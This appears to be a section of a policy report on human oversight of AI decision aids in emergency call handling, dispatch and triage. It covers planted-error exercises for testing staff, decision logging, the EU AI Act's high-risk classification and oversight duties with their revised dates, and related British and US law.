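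Services can test whether their staff would catch the software's mistakes. In an exercise, trainers could insert 20 wrong recommendations among several hundred correct ones and count how many the staff catch in the time a real call allows. If they catch only two, having a person approve each recommendation adds little safety and mainly provides someone to blame. The service would then have to give the staff more time or information, restrict what the software does, or accept responsibility for letting it decide.

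A log should show what the software displayed when the commander made a decision, because a later version of the map may include a hazard that nobody could see then. British commanders can already explain their decisions using the three decision controls, and a short note of why they overrode an aid would protect them better than a record showing only that they did.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act regulates much of this software. It classes AI systems as "high-risk" if they are meant to evaluate or classify emergency calls, to dispatch police, fire or medical services or set their priorities, or to triage emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples.

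| Tool | Status in the draft | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Listens to a call and alerts the handler to signs of a life-threatening emergency | High-risk | It helps to classify the call |
| Flags urgent calls waiting in a queue | High-risk | It classifies calls, even though a person decides |
| Transcribes a call and picks out keywords | Not high-risk | It does not evaluate the call |
| Predicts a wildfire and recommends where to send staff | High-risk | It influences dispatch |
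| Shows a commander where casualties are, using drones and sensors | Exempt | It presents facts without ranking patients |

Under this reading, the Copenhagen warning would be high-risk even though handlers could ignore it. The Commission states explicitly that adding a person does not by itself make a system low-risk. This is sensible because a nominal check may achieve little.

The distinction between facts and evaluations is less reliable. A transcript that leaves out "he's sort of snoring" can mislead a handler as badly as a wrong classification, and a casualty map can omit everyone under the trees. An assistant that suggests fire tactics, without dispatching crews or ranking patients, also seems to fall outside this part of the list. Services should test such tools even where the Act does not require it. The guidelines are a draft and will not be binding, though Jones Day, in *Draft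 EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), expects regulators to use them as a benchmark.

High-risk systems remain legal, but their makers and users have to meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and transparency. Article 14 covers human oversight. It requires makers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
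- interpret its output correctly
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- disregard or reverse its output, or stop it safely.

A separate article requires the service using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together these rules address most of the causes of nominal oversight, but they don't specify how many errors an overseer must catch. A call handler with an override button and an hour's training might formally satisfy them. The exercise with planted errors would be better evidence that an overseer can catch the system's mistakes.

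These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The duties for emergency call, dispatch and triage systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A triage aid that counts as a medical device may instead come under the date for regulated products, which is 2 August 2028 according to Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

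Systems already on the market by then are largely exempt until their makers change the design significantly, but the Act as passed in 2024 gave public authorities a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for older systems. A fire service that buys a dispatch aid in 2027 could therefore use it for some time before the oversight rules applied, so it would be wise to write those rules into the contract.

### Britain and the United States

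Neither Britain nor the United States has a general AI law like the EU's, so existing laws each cover part of the problem. In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their staff's safety as far as is reasonably practicable, and it would apply to a robot or a flashover alarm as it does to other equipment. Medical device rules in both countries cover some diagnostic and triage software.

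The three systems treat human involvement differently. In Britain, data protection law gives people extra safeguards, including the right to contest the decision, when software makes a significant decision about them without "meaningful human involvement". These safeguards are little help to someone waiting for an ambulance, but the wording implies that approving every decision without considering it does not count as meaningful involvement.

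In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software from medical device rules if, among other conditions, health professionals can review the basis for its recommendations and do not have to rely mainly on them. A doctor choosing a long-term medicine may have time for that review, but a paramedic whose patient is bleeding to death does not, so a maker would find it hard to justify the exemption for software that gives urgent advice. The United States regulates some software less partly because people can check it, whereas the EU requires that people be able to check any emergency system it classes as high-risk.
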